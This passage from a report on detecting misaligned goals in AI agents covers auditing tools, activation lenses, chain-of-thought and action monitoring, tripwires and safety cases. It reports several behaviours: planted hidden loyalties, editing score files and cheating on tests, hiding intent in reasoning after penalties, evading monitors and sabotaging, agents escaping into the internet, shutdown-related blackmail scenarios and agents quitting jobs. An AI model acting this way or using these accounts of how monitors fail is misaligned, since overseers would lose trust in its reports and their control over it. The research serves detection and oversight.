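In the much broader *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of writing reward functions that other systems could wirehead. For each behaviour, they trained one copy of the model on conversations that demonstrated it and another on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used a milder and a stronger method to train separate versions of each model not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

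An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It knew that there was a planted behaviour to find, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. These are some of the average success rates:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
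| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers that begin with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without looking inside the model. White-box tools raised the agent's average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession. On the models that had the stronger training, the agent scored about 4 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

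Raw text completion found the behaviour more than 80 per cent of the time in models trained on documents, but it helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had the stronger training. A model that has just been trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault will tend to reproduce them when asked to continue a piece of text. A goal that grew out of ordinary rewards would involve no such documents, so the method may be less successful at detecting it.

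Sparse autoencoders helped little on average but made a large difference in one case. On one of the models biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. Two of the batch tools did better, at 15 of 16.

In another case, the agent missed the evidence it was shown. The model often wrote code that merely returned the answers needed to pass its tests. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it. This could be a serious problem in detecting a degenerate goal, since few auditors would guess that a hard-working agent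 has the goal of ending the run.

A capable human auditor would probably do better than Haiku. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

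### Watching a model change during training

An auditor with records from throughout a model's training can look for what changed, while one who has only the finished model has to work out what is odd about it.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure changes in a model's character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. To measure flattery, for example, researchers collect a set of flattering answers and a set of answers that aren't, average the model's activations for each set, and subtract the second average from the first to get the persona vector. If the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the vector would be (4, 0), so a rise in the first activation would indicate more flattery. Researchers can check that the vector affects behaviour because adding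 it to the activations makes the model more flattering and subtracting it makes the model less so.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which extends this method, reports that the original work showed persona vectors can detect shifts caused by fine-tuning. Detecting a shift is useful, but a warning must also come before the behaviour appears.

*Trait-space Monitoring* sets out a procedure that could provide one. It compares each saved version of the model with the original on the same 115 neutral prompts:

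drift = (average reading now − average reading before training) / size of the original activations

This method gives a drift score to each of seven traits and, for comparison, to each of the 256 features of a sparse autoencoder. The prompts are unrelated to the training task, so a score could change while the model's answers to them still looked normal. A developer who saw a trait's score rising steadily could stop the run and read what the model was writing. This would have helped the OpenAI team whose model began writing explicit text overnight.

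To detect self-termination, the developer would need a vector for something like wanting to stop. Asking a model to act as if it wanted to stop would easily produce a vector, but it might capture weariness or drama in the writing instead. An agent that had learned that quitting is rewarded could score low on this vector until it quit.

### Drift away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues looked for a single measure of how far a model has moved from its usual character. They had three openly available models play 275 roles, from tutor to ghost, while answering 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the model's normal answers. The difference is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model that scores high on it is behaving like the usual helpful assistant.

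They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, a user kept insisting that Qwen 3 32B was conscious. The model's score fell over several turns, and the model eventually assured the user, whose family was worried, that they were not losing touch with reality.

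To test whether drift predicts bad behaviour, Lu and colleagues gave the models 2,750 opening turns and followed each with 440 harmful requests. Models complied more often on the next turn when their score on the opening turn was lower. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the score accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. It therefore gives one turn of warning, but it is imprecise. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models complied more often as the demon.

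The researchers could also act on the reading. They set a minimum value, τ, and topped up the activations whenever the score fell below it:

new activations = old activations − v × min(score − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the axis, with length 1. If τ is 5 and the score is 3, the formula adds 2 units in the assistant's direction; if the score is 7, it changes nothing. Applying the formula cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to change the model's character, without reducing performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

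When the researchers pushed models very far from the assistant persona, some began to write mystical, theatrical prose. This resembles the spiritual exchanges between copies of Claude, which also began with talk of consciousness. A falling score might have given early warning of those exchanges, but the researchers did not test Claude or any model trained to reason before answering.

The axis would be less useful for detecting an agent that loses its goal on a long job. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding. A trading agent that has drifted from pursuing low emissions to profit is still behaving like an assistant, and so is an agent that politely reports that its work is complete and exits. The score also depended mainly on the latest user message, and an agent working alone for days may not receive any.

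### Reading words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that can detect concepts nobody chose in advance. It estimates which words a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. The researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at each layer affects the model's final layer, and averaged this effect over 1,000 ordinary texts. They multiply the current activations by this averaged effect and convert the result into a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

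The researchers applied the lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words never appeared in a version of the model without the planted objective. They are better evidence of a goal than words related to the question's topic would be, because the multiplication had nothing to do with reward.

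In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "realistic" when the model decided on the edit and "manipulation" while it typed the false numbers. A company whose agent was about to max out a complaint counter would want to see words like these in time to block the edit.

The strongest evidence for an early warning comes from a model that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tasks. They trained it first on documents about ways to cheat and then with rewards on real coding tasks, where it began to cheat often. They looked for words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model started to answer 40 ordinary coding requests. These words were almost absent from a normal model but were already common in this one after it had trained on the documents,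 before it received any reward for cheating.

It is hard to know how much of this reflects a forming intention. The documents were about cheating, so they could have produced these words regardless of what the model later did. A useful comparison would be a second model that was given the same documents but never learned to cheat. If the lens gave the same readings for that model, it would have detected only the effect of the documents.

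### When a representation does not drive behaviour

Another experiment with the lens shows that a reading could mislead. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening", "survival" and "shutdown". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so an alarm based on those words would have gone off even though the model then behaved well.

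The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these and similar words from the model's activations, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore restrained the model somewhat, though it still refused in the great majority of runs after the words were removed. Only an intervention like this can show whether a concept affects the model's choice or merely accompanies it.

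Even a word that matters can be ambiguous, because the lens produces a list of separate words without showing how they fit together. "Shutdown" could appear near the top for an agent that wants to avoid being shut down, for one that wants it to happen, and for one that has just read an email about it. The lens also works best for concepts that a single token can name, and the researchers warn that it might miss well-practised behaviour. An agent that has quit in thousands of training runs may quit again with too little thought for the lens to pick up.

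### Planted goals and accidental ones

Nearly all of these results come from faults that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, readable part of a model, so planted faults may be easier to find than those that develop gradually across many tasks. The auditors also knew there was something to find.

One fault in *AuditBench* was accidental. After the investigator agents had finished, the researchers had a language model search 11,060 of their transcripts for strange behaviour that nobody had planted. In about 20 per cent of them, the audited model had continued past the end of its answer and written the user's next message. The cause was a mistake in the data for the stronger training against confession, where 11.2 per cent of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's. The researchers corrected the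 data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

They found this fault by reading the models' outputs, without using activations, and it was easy to see once something checked for it. An accidental goal that had not yet affected any output would be much harder to detect, and *AuditBench* did not include such a case.

### Training on the signal

Once developers can measure an unwanted trait, they will be tempted to train the model until the reading goes down, which could ruin the measurement. For example, if the model represents a plan to quit in activation a, training against high scores on the probe 2a − b might remove the plan, or it might move the plan to a third activation, c, which the probe ignores. The score would fall in both cases. A frozen sparse autoencoder has the same weakness because it can describe only the patterns that existed when researchers trained it.

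This argument is about what could happen, and its importance depends on how easily a real model can move information around. Some evidence suggests that a change in the signal can accompany a real change in behaviour. In the July 2026 work, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then became more prominent in the lens during uninterrupted tasks. In a test where the model reported on bugs that an agent had made up, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the new words from its activations, the score rose to 0.22, so those words accounted for most of the drop.

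In a separate test of deception, removing the words undid only part of the improvement. If developers routinely trained models this way, auditors would learn less from seeing "honest" in the lens than they do now. A sensible precaution is to keep some measurements out of training and use them only for checking.

### What would count as finding an unknown goal

A convincing test would need goals that nobody planted. Researchers could train several hundred customer-service agents in the simulation described earlier, where helping customers and emptying the queue score equally well. They would vary the rest of the training but include no documents that describe either goal. Some agents would probably learn one goal and some the other, and at that stage nobody would know which agents had learned which goal.

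Auditors would then examine the agents before any had the chance to delete a complaint, without knowing whether there was a fault or what kind to look for. For each agent, they would record what they thought its goal was and predict what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Only then would the researchers give every agent a delete command, an exit command and other new options, and compare its behavior with the predictions.

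To show that a model's internals matter, auditors who use them would have to outperform auditors who can only chat with the model and read transcripts. They should also be able to change the agent's choice as predicted, for example from deleting complaints to answering them, by altering the representation they identified.

The auditors would also have to avoid flagging sound agents. By the rule from the previous section, they would need to test about 60 sound agents without a false alarm to show that their false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent. Even a 5 per cent rate might be too high. If 1 agent in 100 has a degenerate goal, and the method catches 80 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest, only about 14 per cent of its alarms will be correct. Developers could accept this if checking an alarm took an afternoon, but probably not if each alarm delayed a release.

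## What tests and monitoring can reveal

Developers can also look for a wrong goal in a model's behavior, starting during training. Training software already records the reward for each attempt, how many steps it took and how it ended. Developers can check these records easily, without interpreting the model's activations.

### Warning signs during training

A sudden jump in reward may mean the model has found a shortcut or learned a useful skill. A measure not used in training can help tell these apart. For instance, when Africa and Ting let a model grade itself, its reward rose to 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at 0.05.

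Falling variety is another sign, because a model that relies on one trick tends to repeat itself. Developers can measure variety with entropy. If an agent begins its attempts in four equally common ways, the entropy of its first step is 2 bits. If it begins 97 per cent of them the same way and 1 per cent in each of the other three ways, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. But variety also falls when a model learns the right way to do something, so someone has to read the repeated outputs to tell which has happened.

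Attempts can become unusually long, as they would have for the agent that stayed at the top of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge, or short, as they do when an agent learns to quit.

Suppose developers train an agent to fix software bugs. It earns 10 points for a fix, loses 0.1 points per step and must stop after 100 steps. Half the bugs are easy. When the agent attempts a hard one, it succeeds 20 per cent of the time, after 80 steps, and otherwise runs out of time. The attempt therefore scores either 2 or −10, for an average of −7.6. Quitting after 5 steps scores −0.5. Over the course of training, the agent gets faster at easy bugs and learns to quit the hard ones:

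| Stage of training | Average reward | Bugs fixed | Average steps | Runs the agent ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.8 | 60% | 68 | 0% |
| Middle | 1.2 | 55% | 43 | 25% |
| End | 3.3 | 50% | 18 | 50% |

A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement, and the falling number of steps would look like efficiency. By the middle of training, the share of bugs fixed has dropped by only 5 percentage points, which could be mistaken for random variation, but the jump in early endings is much easier to notice.

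The developer could then test whether the rewards are causing the agent to quit. Under these rules, attempting a hard bug is better than quitting only if the agent succeeds more than 79 per cent of the time. Deducting another 10 points for an early exit would make quitting the worse choice. If the agent still quit after retraining under the new rule, a persistent habit or a final goal of stopping would become more plausible. The developer might also decide that the agent is right to give up on some bugs, in which case quitting early on those bugs is not a fault.

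OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company counts warnings about misaligned behaviour at successive points in reinforcement learning and uses the trend to decide whether to continue or change a run. The failures it lists for its fixed tests include bypassing restrictions and hiding obstacles from users, but not quitting a job early.

### Automated audits before release

Before release, developers can test a model in situations that training did not include. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, automates part of this work. A person describes a situation in a few sentences, and an auditor model simulates the user and the tools. The auditor holds a long conversation with the model being tested and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception.

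Anthropic first tried Petri with 111 descriptions on 14 models. Some models tried to report supposed wrongdoing that was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seemed to respond more to a familiar kind of story than to any real harm. Petri has no overall accuracy figure, because nobody knows how many faults the models had.

Bloom, which Anthropic released that December, measures how often a model shows a specified behaviour. It analyses a description of the behaviour, creates scenarios to elicit it, runs them and judges the results. To test Bloom, Anthropic gave a model ten different sets of instructions, each producing an odd behaviour. Bloom's scores separated the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases; in the tenth, the ordinary model showed much the same behaviour. Scores from the best judge model had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

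To test for self-termination with Bloom, a developer would first have to think of the problem and describe it, perhaps as "ends a job early although it could finish". Petri might find the behaviour without such a description, but only if the auditor gave the model a way to exit and a job long enough to trigger the behaviour.

Long jobs are hard to simulate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, and before letting staff use the model again, it built new tests from those failures and added monitoring that follows a whole run.

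Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI studied models that often reason about being tested, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use near misses to estimate failures that a small test would not show. A query that has never produced a bad answer may still have a 1 per cent chance of producing one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and measure it by sampling many answers to the query or reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

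Their method looks at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. If we write that probability as 10^−k, the method assumes that k shrinks by the same ratio each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.1 per cent, so k = 3, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 per cent, so k = 2. The ratio is 2/3, which gives these forecasts:

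| Queries | k | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | about 5% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | about 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest probabilities in the test so that this pattern becomes straight, then fit a line to them. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

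The researchers first tried to forecast whether Claude models would give users dangerous chemical or biological information. Using 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases, and in 72 per cent across all the sample sizes they tried. Their forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

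A second set of tests relates more closely to shutdown. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding being taken offline and copying important information elsewhere. They then used a smaller sample, in which no instructions had led the model to prefer the misaligned answer, to estimate how often instructions would do so. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

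A developer could reverse these questions and ask whether an assistant would shut itself down when it should carry on. But Jones and colleagues warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in more open situations. They also assume that test queries resemble those in real use.

Running time is also a problem for long jobs. Estimating one elicitation probability from 100 samples is easy if each sample is a short answer, but it takes 10,000 hours of running time if each sample is a 100-hour job. The method needs such an estimate for hundreds of jobs. Developers could save time by restarting the agent from points late in a job, where it seems closest to quitting, but they would need to know which points those were.

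### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, announcing on 28 September that the model did not meet its standards. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model did not accurately report its actions in some tests. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

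In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the decision as an example of holding a model back until it could meet the company's safety standards.

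This shows that tests can stop a release even when a company has a commercial reason to go ahead. It is harder to judge how good the tests were. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations on which the model did worse. The company could also compare the model with an earlier one, which makes a decline easier to spot than a fault both models share.

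Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. Developers who train agents not to quit could therefore produce agents that continue when they should stop and ask. Because fixing one of these errors may cause the other, a test for self-termination should count both.

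### Reading a model's reasoning

Once an agent is working, a monitor can read its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this text might reveal a bad intention. A model may need to write out its reasoning to complete a hard task, or it may tend to do so even when it does not need to.

Most current language models have to write down intermediate results when a task takes enough dependent steps. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards, so a result from the top of the stack can reach the bottom only if the model writes it down and reads it again. Suppose a model has 60 layers and a plan takes 300 steps, each depending on the one before. Even if every layer completed one step, the model would need five passes and would have to write something down between them. Korbak and colleagues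 add that people can usually understand this text, because models learn to write from human language.

In the best-known test of this idea, from 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat. One of its tricks was to end the testing program before all the tests had run. Its intention to cheat was often explicit in its reasoning, and a monitor that could read that reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only the model's actions and answers.

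Baker and colleagues then penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With a strong enough penalty, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. This is direct evidence that training against a warning signal can ruin the signal. Korbak and colleagues list other ways to lose it, such as much longer training on outcomes alone, which might make the written reasoning drift away from readable English, and new kinds of model that might reason without writing anything.

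Some researchers advise developers to measure how easy a model is to monitor and to consider the result when deciding whether to train or release it. If the measure falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate the model's written reasoning for legibility, meaning whether a reader can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. High ratings would be better evidence that a monitor can follow a hard calculation than that it can detect why an agent quits, because the agent's reasons for quitting need not be part of its reasoning about the task.

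A chain of thought is most likely to reveal self-termination if it takes planning. An agent that intends to work normally until it can prevent a restart has a lot to work out, and some of that reasoning should appear in the text. But one that has learned to issue an exit command when a task looks hard may need no reasoning at all. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms would always require difficult reasoning, and warn that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety.

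### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

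OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary text, which suggests that the problem may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These results also come mainly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do but not how often it would do so without being told to.

In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better alignment, but monitorability also fell, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. For example, if Sol misbehaved in 1 per cent of tasks and the monitor caught 80 per cent of those cases, it would give warnings in 0.8 per cent of tasks. A warning rate of 0.4 per cent for Astra could then mean that it misbehaved half as often, or that it misbehaved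 just as often and the monitor caught only 40 per cent of cases. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but the number of warnings alone cannot show which is correct.

OpenAI later proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become, and that the criteria for passing the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The company says monitoring gets harder as capability grows, which would make it least reliable for the systems people worry about most.

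### Watching actions and stopping a run

Monitoring also covers what an agent does with its tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI expanded after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is a false alarm, they must pause the activity that triggered it. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models.

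NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the system worked by the end of October. Probes first scan a model's internal activity, then a reviewer model reads the reasoning and tool use behind anything they flag. If the reviewer also flags the activity, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. The reviewer also sees a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes let through. If the probes missed the same kind of failure 60 times, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that this sample included at least one case, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Activity from the most advanced training runs goes straight to the reviewer.

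OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the system after learning what had happened, so this was an easier test than a new incident would be. In September, when a model in training reached the internet through a network fault, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

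Some responses don't have to wait for a person. A tripwire is a condition that, once triggered, stops a system automatically. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, which can carry out such a stop. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks whether that job may continue before the job produces more output. After an instruction to stop, the job can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, every job stops.

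A developer could guard against wireheading with a tripwire that stops the agent if anything other than the scoring program changes the scoring file. Self-termination calls for a different response, because stopping the agent would give it the outcome it was seeking. Delaying the exit command until the software has saved the agent's recent reasoning, and blocking any accompanying deletion, would be more useful. An ordinary tripwire could also give an agent that wants to stop a reason to misbehave, since setting it off would bring about the shutdown. Conitzer's sandboxes use this incentive deliberately. Automatic stops should also clearly record their cause, because otherwise they will make an agent's own exits harder to find.

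### A supervisor that corrects drift

Stopping an agent that has drifted from its goal may waste hours of good work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) tests a supervising model that tries to bring the agent back instead. After each step, the supervisor makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether to intervene. If the probability of "yes" is high enough, it usually reasons at more length and writes guidance.

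To train the supervisor, the researchers returned to points partway through earlier runs and compared several interventions with leaving the agent alone. Suppose the agent would score 40 if left alone, and 70, 40 or 10 under three possible interventions. Those three scores differ from 40 by an average of 20, so the supervisor learns that intervening at this point matters and learns to prefer the intervention that led to 70.

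The agent answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Without supervision, it averaged 42.7 out of 100 on seven sets of questions. An untrained supervisor raised this average by 1.84 points, while a trained one raised it by 6.66 points and intervened an average of 0.93 times per task. Making a plan in advance or checking the answer afterwards helped less. The trained supervisor also added 5.92 to 15.78 points to the scores of three agents it had not trained with.

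Training mattered even more when five agents worked together. An untrained supervisor that intervened every time one agent passed work to another was worse than no supervisor, lowering the average by 7.14 points, while a trained one raised it by 5.34.

These results are weaker evidence of lost goals than the term "goal drift" suggests. In one example, the agent had found the actress it needed but kept searching for information about the same film. It was wasting effort on a subtask rather than pursuing an unintended goal. The supervisor was also a stronger model than the agent it was trained with, so some of the gain may have come from good advice about the question. Both were small models, and every training question had an answer that a program could check. Training a supervisor for a job that takes weeks and has no clear answer would be much harder.

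### Safety cases for continuing training

Developers have to decide whether all these tests and monitors are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make such an argument earlier, for reinforcement learning on their most advanced models.

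The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* outlines a plan in which developers would avoid rewarding cheating, contain the models securely and monitor them during training. Automated graders would not see the chain of thought, so that training would put less pressure on models to hide their intentions. Developers would also store transcripts where nobody could alter them. These transcripts would also help investigators explain a self-termination.

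IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. According to Raj, by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi welcomes the proposal but doubts that following all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if safeguards stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. This would matter for self-termination, because an agent's attempt to use a disabled exit command would be a clear warning that did no harm.

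A safety case can look stronger than it is if its parts depend on each other. Suppose training has a 10 per cent chance of giving an agent a reason to quit, tests have a 20 per cent chance of missing this, and monitoring has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If these chances are independent, the chance that the problem arises and goes undetected is 0.6 per cent. But if tests and monitoring both rely on the agent's chain of thought, they may miss the same cases. If monitoring missed every case that the tests missed, the chance would be 2 per cent.

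*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers also need to establish what harm a model could do without writing out its reasoning. Outside assessors may help with questions like this. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

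The best early sign and the best method of detection depend on the kind of failure:

| Failure | Earliest plausible sign | Method that could catch it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Reward rises but a separate measure of the work does not | Outside checks on results, tripwires on scoring files, monitoring of reasoning | Moderate: researchers have caught related cheating in trained models, but not a lasting goal of reward |
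| Self-termination | The agent ends more runs early, especially hard ones | Records of why each run ended, then retraining with different rewards for stopping | Good for simple simulated agents, very weak for language-model agents |
| Drift | The agent keeps pursuing a subtask it has finished, or departs from its instructions | A trained supervisor, or restating the instructions | Moderate: controlled experiments show gains, but mostly on short or artificial tasks |
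| Breakdown | Repeated actions, or contradictory accounts of the task | Monitoring of whole runs, and tests with repeated failure | Moderate: the signs are easy to see in known cases, but few studies test how early they appear |
| Learned wrong goal | Behaviour changes when the goal and the reward no longer coincide | Varied tests, automated audits and study of the model's internals | Good in small games and for some planted behaviours, weak for unknown goals in large models |
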